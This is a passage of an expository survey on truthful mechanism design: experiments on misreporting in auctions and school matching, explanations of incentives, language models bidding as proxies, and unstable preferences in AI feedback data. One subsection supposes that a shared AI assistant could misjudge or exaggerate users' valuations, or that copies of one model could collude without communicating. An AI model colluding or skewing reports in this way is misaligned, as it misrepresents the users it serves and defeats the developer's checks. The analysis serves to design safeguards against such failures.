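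Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) therefore proposed a stricter standard, secure implementation, under which honesty must be a dominant strategy and every equilibrium must lead to the right decision. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, reports that hardly any mechanisms meet it. One that does is a version of VCG for choosing a point on a scale. Suppose two people choose a level of caution, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal. The mechanism picks the midpoint of the two reported ideals and charges each person the other's reported loss. If your ideal is 4 and the other person reports 8, your results are as follows:

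| Your report | Level chosen | Your loss | Your fee | Total cost to you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 (honest) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Misreporting by $\delta$ lowers your payoff by $\delta^2/2$ whatever the other person reports, so honesty is the only best reply. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared a mechanism of this type with the pivotal mechanism and found that people chose their dominant strategy significantly more often when there was only one equilibrium.

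This doesn't prove that bad equilibria cause the errors, because the secure mechanism also lowers a person's payoff whenever they lie. People can learn from that directly, even if they have never thought about equilibria, whereas under the pivotal mechanism a lie often gives the same result as the truth.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, argue that secure implementation is too strict a requirement because some bad equilibria are implausible. They assume that people make mistakes but choose better reports more often than worse ones. People will then always report honestly some of the time, because no other report is ever better. In the bad equilibrium above, group 2 loses 10 by reporting zero whenever the other two groups report honestly, so it should stop reporting zero.

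A lie can persist only if it would cost the person nothing under every set of honest reports they think the others might make. If group 3 is certain that the others' true values are 60 for A and 40 for B, it can report 1,000 instead of 30 at no cost, and group 2's fee falls from 30 to zero. But if group 3 thinks that group 1 might value A at 500, the same lie could make it pay 460 for something it values at 30.

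Velez and Brown therefore predict that second-price auctions work better when bidders don't know each other's values, and Andreoni and co-authors found this in a 2007 experiment. Median voting is safe whatever people know, because nobody can change the result without affecting their own satisfaction. These predictions apply to experienced people whose behaviour is close to equilibrium, but a stakeholder may report only once.

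If everyone knows everyone else's values, asking for voluntary contributions may even work better than VCG. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* compares the two under this condition and finds that voluntary contributions produced a higher total surplus and did better at leaving nobody worse off.

### Misreporting with careers and schools at stake

Participants in a laboratory may not bother to look for their best strategy when only a few pounds depend on it. Better evidence on high stakes comes from systems that assign students to schools and doctors to hospitals. Many of them use deferred acceptance, which works as follows:

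1. Each applicant submits a ranking, and the system applies to their first choice for them.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. The system sends each rejected applicant to the next school on their list. A school may now drop someone it was keeping in favour of an applicant with higher priority.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

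Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants, because listing a favourite school first doesn't reduce their chances at the others. But *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reports that a substantial share of participants in several countries misreport their preferences. Applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, for instance, often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. Misreporting was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expected stronger competition.

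Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek tested 1,714 American medical students just after they took part in the residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals. In a similar matching task with money at stake, 23% of the students misreported their preferences. *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (Guillen and Veszteg, 2019) notes that these students have high cognitive ability and get excellent advice about the match. The figure measures behaviour in the test rather than in the match itself, where nobody can observe a student's true preferences. But it suggests that even able, well-informed people with recent experience often fail to see that telling the truth is their best strategy.

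*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports another experiment, in which most of the 324 parents and 216 students misreported their preferences. Participants competed in groups of 18 for 18 places at seven schools. Parents and half of the students earned £55 for a place at their top school and £2 for one at their last choice, while the other students played for half as much. Under deferred acceptance, where honesty is a dominant strategy, only 26% of parents and 22% of students ranked the schools honestly. Under two rules that applicants can manipulate, 29% and 23% of parents were honest, so having a dominant strategy made no detectable difference.

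These rates are low partly because a single swap anywhere in a list of seven schools counts as a misreport. In earlier experiments with deferred acceptance, rates of honest reporting ranged from under half to above 90%. But a strategyproof rule doesn't always produce more honesty than a manipulable one. Freer and colleagues cite an experiment by Cerrone and co-authors in which 44% of reports were honest under deferred acceptance and 67% under a variant that people can manipulate.

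The evidence on who makes mistakes is mixed. In the experiment with parents, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less honest, while field studies found the opposite. People who reason well may be more likely to look for a clever strategy when they face an unfamiliar rule only once, and applicants in real systems have more time to learn that none exists. A developer therefore can't assume that choosing educated stakeholders will prevent these mistakes.

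### Honest without knowing why

People may report their true preferences because it is the obvious thing to do, so even honest reports don't show that a mechanism's incentives work. Guillen and Veszteg tested this by reversing the rules. In their version of deferred acceptance, the system applies to the lowest-ranked school first and works its way up, so the dominant strategy is to submit one's true ranking in reverse order. The instructions differed from the usual ones by only a few words. Guillen and Veszteg also reversed top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, which lets students exchange their priorities at different schools.

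The 209 participants, students at Waseda University in Tokyo, each competed against three computer players for places at four schools. A place at their favourite school was worth 1,000 yen (about \$9) and one at their least favourite was worth 50 yen.

| Rule | Submitted their true ranking | Played the dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 68% | 68% |
| Deferred acceptance, reversed | 31% | 16% |
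| Top trading cycles | 46% | 46% |
| Top trading cycles, reversed | 22% | 26% |

Many people still submitted their true ranking under the reversed rules, although it was now a mistake. If people had been honest under the normal rules because they understood the incentives, nearly as many should have found the best strategy under the reversed ones. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of the honesty under the normal rules came from people who followed the default without understanding the game. The experiment probably understates how many people understood the normal rules, because the reversed rules are so odd that some of them may have failed to find the best strategy there.

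Default honesty helps a developer because people don't have to understand a proof that honesty is their best strategy. It may also explain why some people answer ordinary preference surveys honestly, even though exaggerating would benefit them. But it is fragile. Guillen and Veszteg cite experiments in which advice, right or wrong, easily changed what most participants did. A lobby group that tells its members to exaggerate could have the same effect, even if the mechanism ensures that they don't benefit from exaggerating.

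Some people also dislike lying. In a standard experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report, so they can lie without anyone knowing. Many don't lie as much as they profitably could. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms (2026)* proposes to use this aversion by asking people for their type explicitly, so that a false report is plainly a lie. This might discourage some people from misreporting in order to help others. Asking for a bid or a vote discourages this less, because people can think of it as a move in a game.

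### When explaining the incentives makes people less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that a mechanism should be incentive compatible for real people as well as in theory. They call this behavioural incentive compatibility and propose two tests for it. First, telling people how the incentives work should make their reports more truthful. Second, if people choose directly among the rewards on offer, most should pick the one that is best in theory.

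They applied these tests to the binarized scoring rule, a popular way of paying people to report probabilities. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and participants report the probability $q$ that it picked the red one. Their chance of winning \$8 is then

$$1-(1-q)^2 \text{ if the urn is red, and } 1-q^2 \text{ if it is blue.}$$

This is the same squared error that Hao and Duan use to adjust labellers' influence. Because the reward is a chance of a fixed prize, honesty should be the best strategy for anyone who wants to maximise their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. The next table shows the chances of winning for someone who knows that the probability of red is 80%.

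| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which costs 8 cents on average, and makes that chance depend much less on the urn.

The experimenters told participants the true probability before asking for it, so participants only had to repeat the number to report honestly. About 60 undergraduates took part in each version of the experiment, over ten rounds. All of them were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but they received different amounts of detail about the payments.

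| What participants received | False reports, all rounds | When the true probability was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No details of the payments | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

The details nearly doubled the rate of false reports, most of which moved towards 50%. In another version, participants learned the chances of winning gradually from feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The rule also failed the second test, in which participants chose among the pairs of chances without any mention of reporting a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

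These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. As in the original, men reported more confidence in their performance than women did, but the difference disappeared when participants were given details of the payments.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the statistics unlikely, but they did not test new participants. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider evidence in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all discourage truthful reports.

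A developer who tells stakeholders that honesty is their best strategy may not be able to leave out the details. In the experiment, participants could ask for the payment rule at the end, and only one of 60 did, but a company with a large fee at stake would certainly ask.

### What could explain the errors

Misunderstanding is the most natural explanation, and comprehension quizzes don't rule it out. In the experiment with parents, 88% of participants passed the quizzes, yet about three quarters misreported. Guillen and Veszteg object that such quizzes test whether people can follow the rules, which is easier than seeing which strategy is best. *Allocating Students to Schools (2025)*, a review of research on school choice, notes that many applicants misreport even when information is easy to get.

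The calculator in the experiment on probabilities gives a rough measure of one kind of misunderstanding. It reduced false reports by 9 percentage points, a little under half of the 20 points that the payment details had added. The overall reduction could be due to chance, but the evidence for a reduction is stronger for probabilities other than 50%. The remaining errors may come from people who prefer a similar chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. Some participants said they chose 50% because it gave them a 75% chance either way. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

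More detail can also help. In later experiments with the pivotal mechanism, a full table of payoffs greatly increased honesty, while practice in calculating payoffs had almost no effect. That table shows that honesty is never worse than lying, whereas the details of the scoring rule draw attention to a tempting compromise.

Loss aversion is a different kind of explanation, because it means that honesty isn't best for the person after all. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of getting a school worth 50 more to her than the alternative, and a loss relative to her expectations hurts three times as much as an equal gain pleases her. If she succeeds, she gets 50 plus a pleasant surprise worth 45, because she was 90% sure of missing out. If she fails, her disappointment costs her $3 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 15$. On average, ranking the school first is worth

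$$0.1 \times 95 - 0.9 \times 15 = -4,$$

so she does better not to get her hopes up. This fits the finding that applicants misreport more when they expect strong competition. But so does the simpler mistake of thinking that a first choice is wasted on a school that will probably say no.

Rosato and Tymula cite a result by Lange and Ratan that bidding one's true value in auctions is no longer a dominant strategy for loss-averse people. Loss aversion could help explain why the same people bid so differently for a mug and a voucher, since they may weigh gaining a mug differently from losing money. It explains errors in bidding for the voucher less well, because both the prize and the price are money. Another common explanation is that people enjoy winning, but that would lead them to bid too high, and more of Rosato and Tymula's participants bid too low than too high.

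Distrust can also make people misreport. The winner of a second-price auction usually can't see the other bids, so a dishonest seller can invent a higher second bid and overcharge. Dianat and Freer tested this with another 96 bidders. In these auctions, another participant acted as the seller, kept the revenue and could charge the winner any price up to their bid. Bids fell from about 1.01 times the bidder's value to 0.83 times. Sellers often overcharged, but usually by less than they could have. Even when a computer enforced the rule, only 18% of bids were exactly honest, so distrust can't be the main cause of the errors in ordinary experiments.

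Distrust could matter more outside the laboratory, because a developer could secretly inflate VCG fees, for example by inventing an extra participant. A group that suspects this has good reason to understate what it wants.

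## Simpler mechanisms, clearer explanations and delegated reports

If people misreport because they can't see that honesty is best for them, a developer can choose a mechanism that makes this easier to see, explain the existing mechanism better, or let an AI assistant report for them.

### Making honesty obvious

In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values an object at 60 never does better by bidding 70. To see this, she has to compare the two bids against the same set of rival bids, and do so for every possible set. If she only considers what could happen after each bid, she finds that bidding 60 might leave her with nothing, while bidding 70 might win her the object for free.

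An ascending clock auction spares her this reasoning. The price rises, bidders leave when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival left. If everyone is honest, the winner and the price are the same as in the sealed auction. In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed a criterion that separates the two formats. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honest play passes the following test against every possible deviation:

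1. Find the first moment at which honest play and the deviation would differ.
2. Find the worst result that could follow from honest play after that moment, whatever the others do.
3. Find the best result that could follow from the deviation.
4. Check that the worst honest result is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

| Choice of a bidder who values the object at 60 | Worst gain from honest play | Best gain from deviating |
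|---|---|---|
| Sealed auction: bid 60 or 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Clock at 40: stay or leave | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 60: leave or stay | 0 | 0 |

Li found that people played their dominant strategy more often in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, estimated the difference from figures published by Li and by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch. On average, people's bids missed their values by 9.3% of the average value in sealed-bid auctions, 5.8% in clock auctions where they couldn't see rivals leave, and 3.5% in clock auctions where they could. Both kinds of clock auction are obviously strategy-proof, so obvious strategy-proofness can't explain why people did better when they saw their rivals leave.

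It may not explain much of the rest either. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) tested the features of a clock auction separately. They found that seeing the clock and learning when rivals left both improved bidding, but that deciding during the auction instead of beforehand made no significant difference, according to *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026). *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) attributes about half of the total improvement to a passive clock, which displays a rising price but leaves the rules of the sealed auction unchanged, so it does not make the auction obviously strategy-proof. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit from a better display, even where no obviously strategy-proof mechanism exists.

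An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can also fail to help at all. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, had pairs of people divide 20 units of a good, much as two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring. Each person had an ideal amount and lost a dollar for every unit above or below it. If the ideals are 17 and 5, a standard rule gives the second person 5 and the first person the remaining 15. The experiment compared four ways of applying this rule, with 160 participants in total:

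- When both people reported their ideals at the same time, which is strategyproof, they reached the right division in about half of cases, often through false reports.
- In an obviously strategy-proof version, each person started with 10 units and the division moved one unit at a time until somebody stopped it. This did no better.
- When one person reported first and the other could see the report, results improved modestly.
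- When both could adjust their reports for a while and see what each choice would currently give them, results improved greatly.

People made the right choice at individual steps most often in the obviously strategy-proof version, but they had to do so several times in a row. Someone who is right 95% of the time at each step gets through five steps without a mistake only 77% of the time. Two false reports were also less likely to produce the right division by luck in this version.

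Live feedback is harder to recommend for VCG, because a display that helps people find their best report also helps allies find their best joint report. In the first three-group example, groups 2 and 3 would each see that exaggerating costs them nothing and cuts the other's fee.

### Why a shared decision fails the test

Two groups that prefer different assistants can choose between them with a clock auction. The price rises until one group gives up, and the other gets its preferred assistant at that price. This stops working with a third group.

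Suppose group 1 prefers A by some amount between 20 and 80, and groups 2 and 3 each prefer B by some amount between 5 and 50. The developer wants the assistant with the higher total value and must question one group first. No group's answer can determine the winner alone, because either assistant could still win depending on the other two groups' values. Suppose the first question is one that group 2 would answer differently if it valued B at 40 than if it valued B at 30.

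1. If the other groups' values make A win either way, group 2 gets the same payoff whether it answers honestly or not. The same is true if they make B win either way.
2. Both payoffs are therefore possible after an honest answer and after a false one. The worst honest result can match the best false one only if the two payoffs are equal.
3. For a group that values B at 40, they are equal only if it pays exactly 40 more when B wins than when A wins. For a group that values B at 30, the difference must be exactly 30.
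4. In a truthful mechanism, what group 2 pays for a given assistant can't depend on its own report, so the difference can't be both 40 and 30.

The same argument rules out any other informative first question to any group, whatever fees the developer charges. So no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the assistant with the highest total value, even with three groups and two options. Adding options doesn't help, because the mechanism must still handle cases where only two matter. Training a single model for several groups is a decision of this kind, so no redesign can make Sun and colleagues' mechanism obviously strategy-proof while it still maximises total value.

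Matching has a similar limit. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the results of deferred acceptance for every set of school priorities.

The mechanisms that do pass usually give each person a simple choice between a certain outcome and one that can only be better. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) describes auctions in which the price of each bidder's preferred bundle rises, and a bidder who drops out gets a fallback bundle for free. The equivalent for a shared assistant is a veto, where the level of caution could start at its maximum and fall until the first person says stop. Someone whose ideal is 5 loses nothing by waiting while the level is above 5, because until then it can only move closer to her ideal. But if five users' ideals are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the level stops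 at 9, whereas the median is 5. This might suit a limit on dangerous behaviour, where a developer may want the most worried group to decide, but it would be a poor way to choose how often an assistant refuses ordinary requests.

Drawing one person at random and following her choice also passes, if the draw comes before the question.

The criterion is probably too strict as a guide to what people can understand. Even a majority vote between two options fails it, because a voter who prefers A could vote for A and see B win, or vote for B and see A win. Few people are likely to vote against their favourite for that reason.

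### Explaining the mechanism

A developer who has to keep a mechanism can still describe it differently. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested what they call a menu description. The other participants' reports first determine a menu of results you could get, and you then get the item your own report ranks highest. Honesty is best because your report only selects from the menu and can't change it.

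The experiment had 542 participants, some of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online. Each competed with three computer players for four prizes over ten rounds of deferred acceptance. Before playing, each participant received training based on one of five descriptions. Afterwards they answered 18 questions that tested whether they understood that the mechanism was strategyproof.

| Description | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
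|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| A menu, with full details of how to work it out | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| A menu, without the details | 71% | 59% |

Learning how the mechanism worked did little to teach people that honesty was the best strategy. After training on the usual steps, 76% of participants could calculate a result correctly on the first attempt, yet they understood strategyproofness barely better than people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description worked best, but it affected behaviour much less than it affected understanding.

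People who scored below about 75% on the questions ranked the prizes honestly about half the time, and within that range a higher score made little difference. Most of those who scored higher were honest in 80% to 100% of rounds. This is only a correlation, and people who score well may differ in other ways, such as paying more attention. But if understanding caused the difference, that would explain why a moderate rise in average understanding had so little effect, since an explanation may have to give people a full understanding before it changes what they do.

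The short menu description also applies to VCG. A developer could tell each group that the other groups' reports determine a price for every assistant, and that the mechanism picks the assistant for which the group's reported value exceeds the price by the most. But the experiment suggests that many people would still misreport.

Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, registered an experiment on a more flexible kind of explanation, a chatbot that answers questions about the rules but may not recommend a ranking. They planned to give it to half of 200 participants. Some participants would face the reversed version of deferred acceptance that Guillen and Veszteg used, so the results should show whether the chatbot improves understanding or just encourages honesty by default.

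### Calling a misreport a lie

Wording can also appeal to people's conscience. In an experiment by Brown, Park and Velez, reported in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, pairs of workers told an employer whether they were experts or beginners. A beginner earned the same whether she told the truth or claimed to be an expert, but the false claim raised her partner's pay from \$2 to \$4. The employer, who was another participant, earned less for each worker whose type was misreported.

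When the two reports had neutral names, "Option A" and "Option B", beginners told the truth 20% of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they did so 65% of the time. The share of participants who claimed to be experts in all ten rounds fell from 67% to 17%. With the explicit wording, the employer earned \$0.90 more per round and the two workers together earned \$1.01 less.

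Brown, Park and Velez also tried to discourage the false claim through incentives. They added a third option, declining to answer, and set the payments so that honesty was the only dominant strategy. With neutral names, beginners then told the truth 27% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

These participants understood their interests, so the result doesn't show that the wording corrects misunderstanding. It is more relevant to collusion under VCG, where exaggerating to cut an ally's fee is a similar favour. A signed form that asks for "the most this assistant is worth to our hospital" might deter some people who would enter a large number in an unlabelled box. It's less clear how far it would deter a company, because the person who signs may not have chosen the number, and the harm falls on strangers instead of someone in the same room.

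### Language models as bidders

Software might be able to find the best strategy for people who can't find it themselves. Zhu and colleagues let language models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values of up to \$49. They chose four older models that still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The models' bids differed from their values by \$3.20 on average. People usually bid too much in these auctions, but the models mostly bid too little. In many of their written plans, the models planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit, which is sensible when winners pay their own bid but a mistake in a second-price auction.

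Some of the remedies that help people also helped these models. A clock auction brought their bids closer to their values. Telling them that the bid decides whether you win, but not what you pay, reduced the average error to \$1.95, and spelling out what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to \$1.29. Telling them to think about what their opponents would bid raised the average error from \$3.16 to \$3.93.

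Newer models made almost no errors under the standard description. But a menu description, which explained that the other bids set a bidder's "price to win", badly misled two of these models.

| Models | Average error, standard description | Average error, menu description |
|---|---|---|
| The four older models | \$3.20 | \$3.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | \$0.12 | \$2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | \$0.00 | \$8.70 |
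| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | \$0.00 | \$0.00 |

In 145 plans, most of them written after the menu description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction with three bidders, which is two thirds of the value, but then applied it to a second-price auction. Menu descriptions were the kind of wording that helped people most in one experiment, but they did the most damage to a capable model in another. Later models may not make this mistake, but a developer who expects both people and assistants to read the rules should test the wording on both.

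The models also did well at matching. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted rankings for five applicants competing for five places. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the rankings were honest in the two markets that allow a comparison with people, who were honest about 55% of the time in an earlier experiment. Under top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof, Gemini's honesty rate was usually only 70% to 90%. When applicants took turns choosing in a random order, both models were honest at least 99% of the time.

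Models still had difficulty with interdependent values. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's bids in second-price auctions differed from the theoretical bids by 0.2% on average when it knew what the object was worth to it. When the object was worth the same unknown amount to everyone, the average difference was 14.8%. All five models in their study suffered from the winner's curse, more so in first-price auctions.

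### When the assistant gets its user wrong

In these experiments, the researchers told each model exactly what its client wanted. With that information, an assistant using a truthful mechanism only has to report the valuation it was given. A program of a few lines could do this, and the wording of a menu description would never change its report. An assistant is useful for the earlier step of finding out what the user values, which the experiments don't test. That step is even harder if the user has no settled preference.

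Small mistakes about one user do that user little harm. The bidder in the earlier example who valued an object at 60 and bid 70 lost half a token per auction on average. An assistant that overestimated her value by 10 would cost her the same, and one that overestimated it by 20 would cost her 2 tokens.

The danger grows when many people use the same assistant. Suppose 1,000 users choose between A and B under VCG. Half of them value A at 10 each, and the other half value B at 11, so B should win by 5,500 to 5,000. If each user had a different assistant, and each assistant misjudged its user by up to 5 in either direction, the errors would largely cancel out. They would shift the difference between the totals by less than 300 in nearly every case, and B would still win. If all the users instead share one assistant that understates B's value to each supporter by 1.5, B's total falls to 4,750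 and A wins.

Users have little reason to notice an error that all their assistants make. No single user could have changed the result, so VCG charges them all nothing, and a user who spent an hour correcting her assistant would gain nothing. The fees deter lies that change the result, but they don't prevent this kind of shared error. If the developer of the shared model also supplies the assistants, the error might even favour the behaviour the developer already prefers.

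A shared assistant could also make collusion easier. Two groups that plan to exaggerate together under VCG have to trust each other, because a group that exaggerates alone can get a ruinous bill. An assistant that represents both groups and tries to get the best result for each could exaggerate for both, so the groups wouldn't need to trust each other. Separate copies of one model might collude without communicating, because copies that reason alike could each expect the other to exaggerate. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, about 40% of the written plans were word-for-word duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same value and instructions. None of these experiments tested whether copies would collude this way.

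Asking the assistant to explain itself is a weak safeguard. When Zhu and colleagues told the four older models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed the worst case rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids were no better overall. The two changes in wording that clearly improved the bids did not improve the plans' explanations of why honesty is best. When a plan included a specific bid, however, the model almost always submitted that bid or one close to it.

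Users should therefore check the valuation rather than the argument for it. A developer could have the assistant show each user a few concrete choices that follow from its estimate, such as whether she would pay 10 to have A instead of B, and let a simple program submit the answer she confirms. To catch errors the assistant makes about everyone, the developer could also interview a random sample of users without the assistant and compare their average valuation with the average from assisted users.

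## People without a settled preference to report

Comparing an assistant's estimate with what its user says helps only if the user has a settled valuation. Truthful mechanisms also require this, since people can't report a true type they don't have.

Suppose a user says a more permissive medical assistant is worth 10 to her after the developer mentions overdoses, but 40 after the developer mentions patients who couldn't get advice. If the VCG price is 25, what the developer mentions determines whether she gets the assistant. Larger penalties for lying wouldn't help, because both answers are honest. Sun and colleagues allow for small errors in scores, and Landolt and colleagues for random errors in comparisons, but both assume that the underlying values are fixed.

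*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether people's answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on two older lines of research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions again months later, their new answers on several issues were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

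A constructed preference, by contrast, rests on real considerations, but the person forms it while answering, from whatever comes to mind. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose one option over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. The people whose bids for a travel mug contradicted their later choices may also have been forming their preferences as they answered.

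Careless reading and random error can also make answers unstable. The first three examples below come from Ghafouri and colleagues, and the last is invented.

| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 | Letting people say they have no opinion |
| Constructed preference | One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54 | Asking separately whether the reply is balanced and whether it is evasive |
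| Low effort | One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question | Paying for careful reading |
| Random error | Someone whose settled score is about 70 gives 66 one day and 73 the next | Collecting more ratings |

### How stable are ratings of AI responses?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view.

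These labels are interpretations. The researchers counted conflicting scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain them, but a careless click could produce the same scores. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

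The researchers then measured how consistently each person scored prompts within themes such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the person's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will score a prompt. Most people's average ratios were below 1, so their scores were somewhat consistent within themes.

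People in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. The paper's summary mistakenly presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

To test whether this could change decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. However, dropping half the annotators at random would also flip some close cases. In the detailed results, keeping only the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, compared with 11 for the less consistent half.

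The consistency measure can also mislead because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 20 to a question about preventing self-harm will look inconsistent, although both scores are sensible. Some people with high ratios may therefore be drawing finer distinctions rather than answering without a view.

A developer can't easily avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting different people. Age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

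### Errors by people who know what they want

Even people with a settled preference may fail to report it correctly. *Complexity Beyond Incentives* (Hakimov and Khanna, 2026) tested this with 810 students in Wuhan. Each student received a formula that scored 27 college programmes by university, field of study and tuition, so everyone had a true ranking. An on-screen calculator computed any programme's score.

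One group of students did not compete for places, and earned more the closer their ranking came to the true one. The others competed under serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns in order of priority and each gets the best remaining programme on their list. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. Some students ranked all 27 programmes, while others used a simpler form or picked a programme when their turn came.

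The table shows how often students' reports or choices identified the best programme still available at their turn. The researchers simulated the turns for the group that did not compete for places. With "strict priority", university mattered most, then field, then tuition. With a "weighted sum", students had to trade these off, and in the last column the importance of tuition also depended on the university.

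| Task | All | Strict priority | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, paid only for accuracy | 77% | 92% | 68% | 70% |
| Full ranking, competing for places | 56% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| Separate ranking of each attribute | 48% | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Separate rankings plus weights | 50% | 58% | 47% | 45% |
| One choice when called | 84% | 92% | 86% | 75% |

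Students who had no strategic reason to misreport still reported their preferences incorrectly 23% of the time. Competing for places raised the error rate by another 21 percentage points, which Hakimov and Khanna attribute mainly to misunderstood incentives. Among students who competed with a full ranking, total payoffs were 8.8% below what honest reports would have achieved, compared with 1.9% for those who chose one at a time.

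The two simpler forms didn't help. Asking students for weights did slightly worse than asking for a full ranking, even when their preferences were weighted sums, partly because the form treated the steps between first, second and third place as equal. A developer might be tempted to ask for weights because several mechanisms for training AI assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features. Ranking each attribute separately gave no significant advantage, even when students' preferences had exactly the structure the form assumed.

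Choosing one programme at a time worked best, and accuracy rose as fewer options remained. This is encouraging for RLHF, since comparing two responses involves the fewest possible options. But these students had a formula and a calculator, and people judging how cautious an assistant should be have neither.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

Most of the truthful mechanisms in earlier sections assume that people already know their valuations and only need a reason to reveal them. Annotators must first read and compare the responses, which takes work that the developer can't observe. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore model an annotator who chooses both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. They want a payment scheme to have three properties:

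- **Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.** As the name suggests, annotators shouldn't be able to settle into an equilibrium in which they answer without looking, like the raters in the earlier example who called every response harmless.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility.** This is a version of Bayesian incentive compatibility.
- **Effort competitiveness.** The name suggests that careful work should pay at least as well as the alternatives.

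Manyika and colleagues propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three. Other papers, including *Carrot and Stick* (2024) and *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), also adapt peer prediction to comparisons and rankings.

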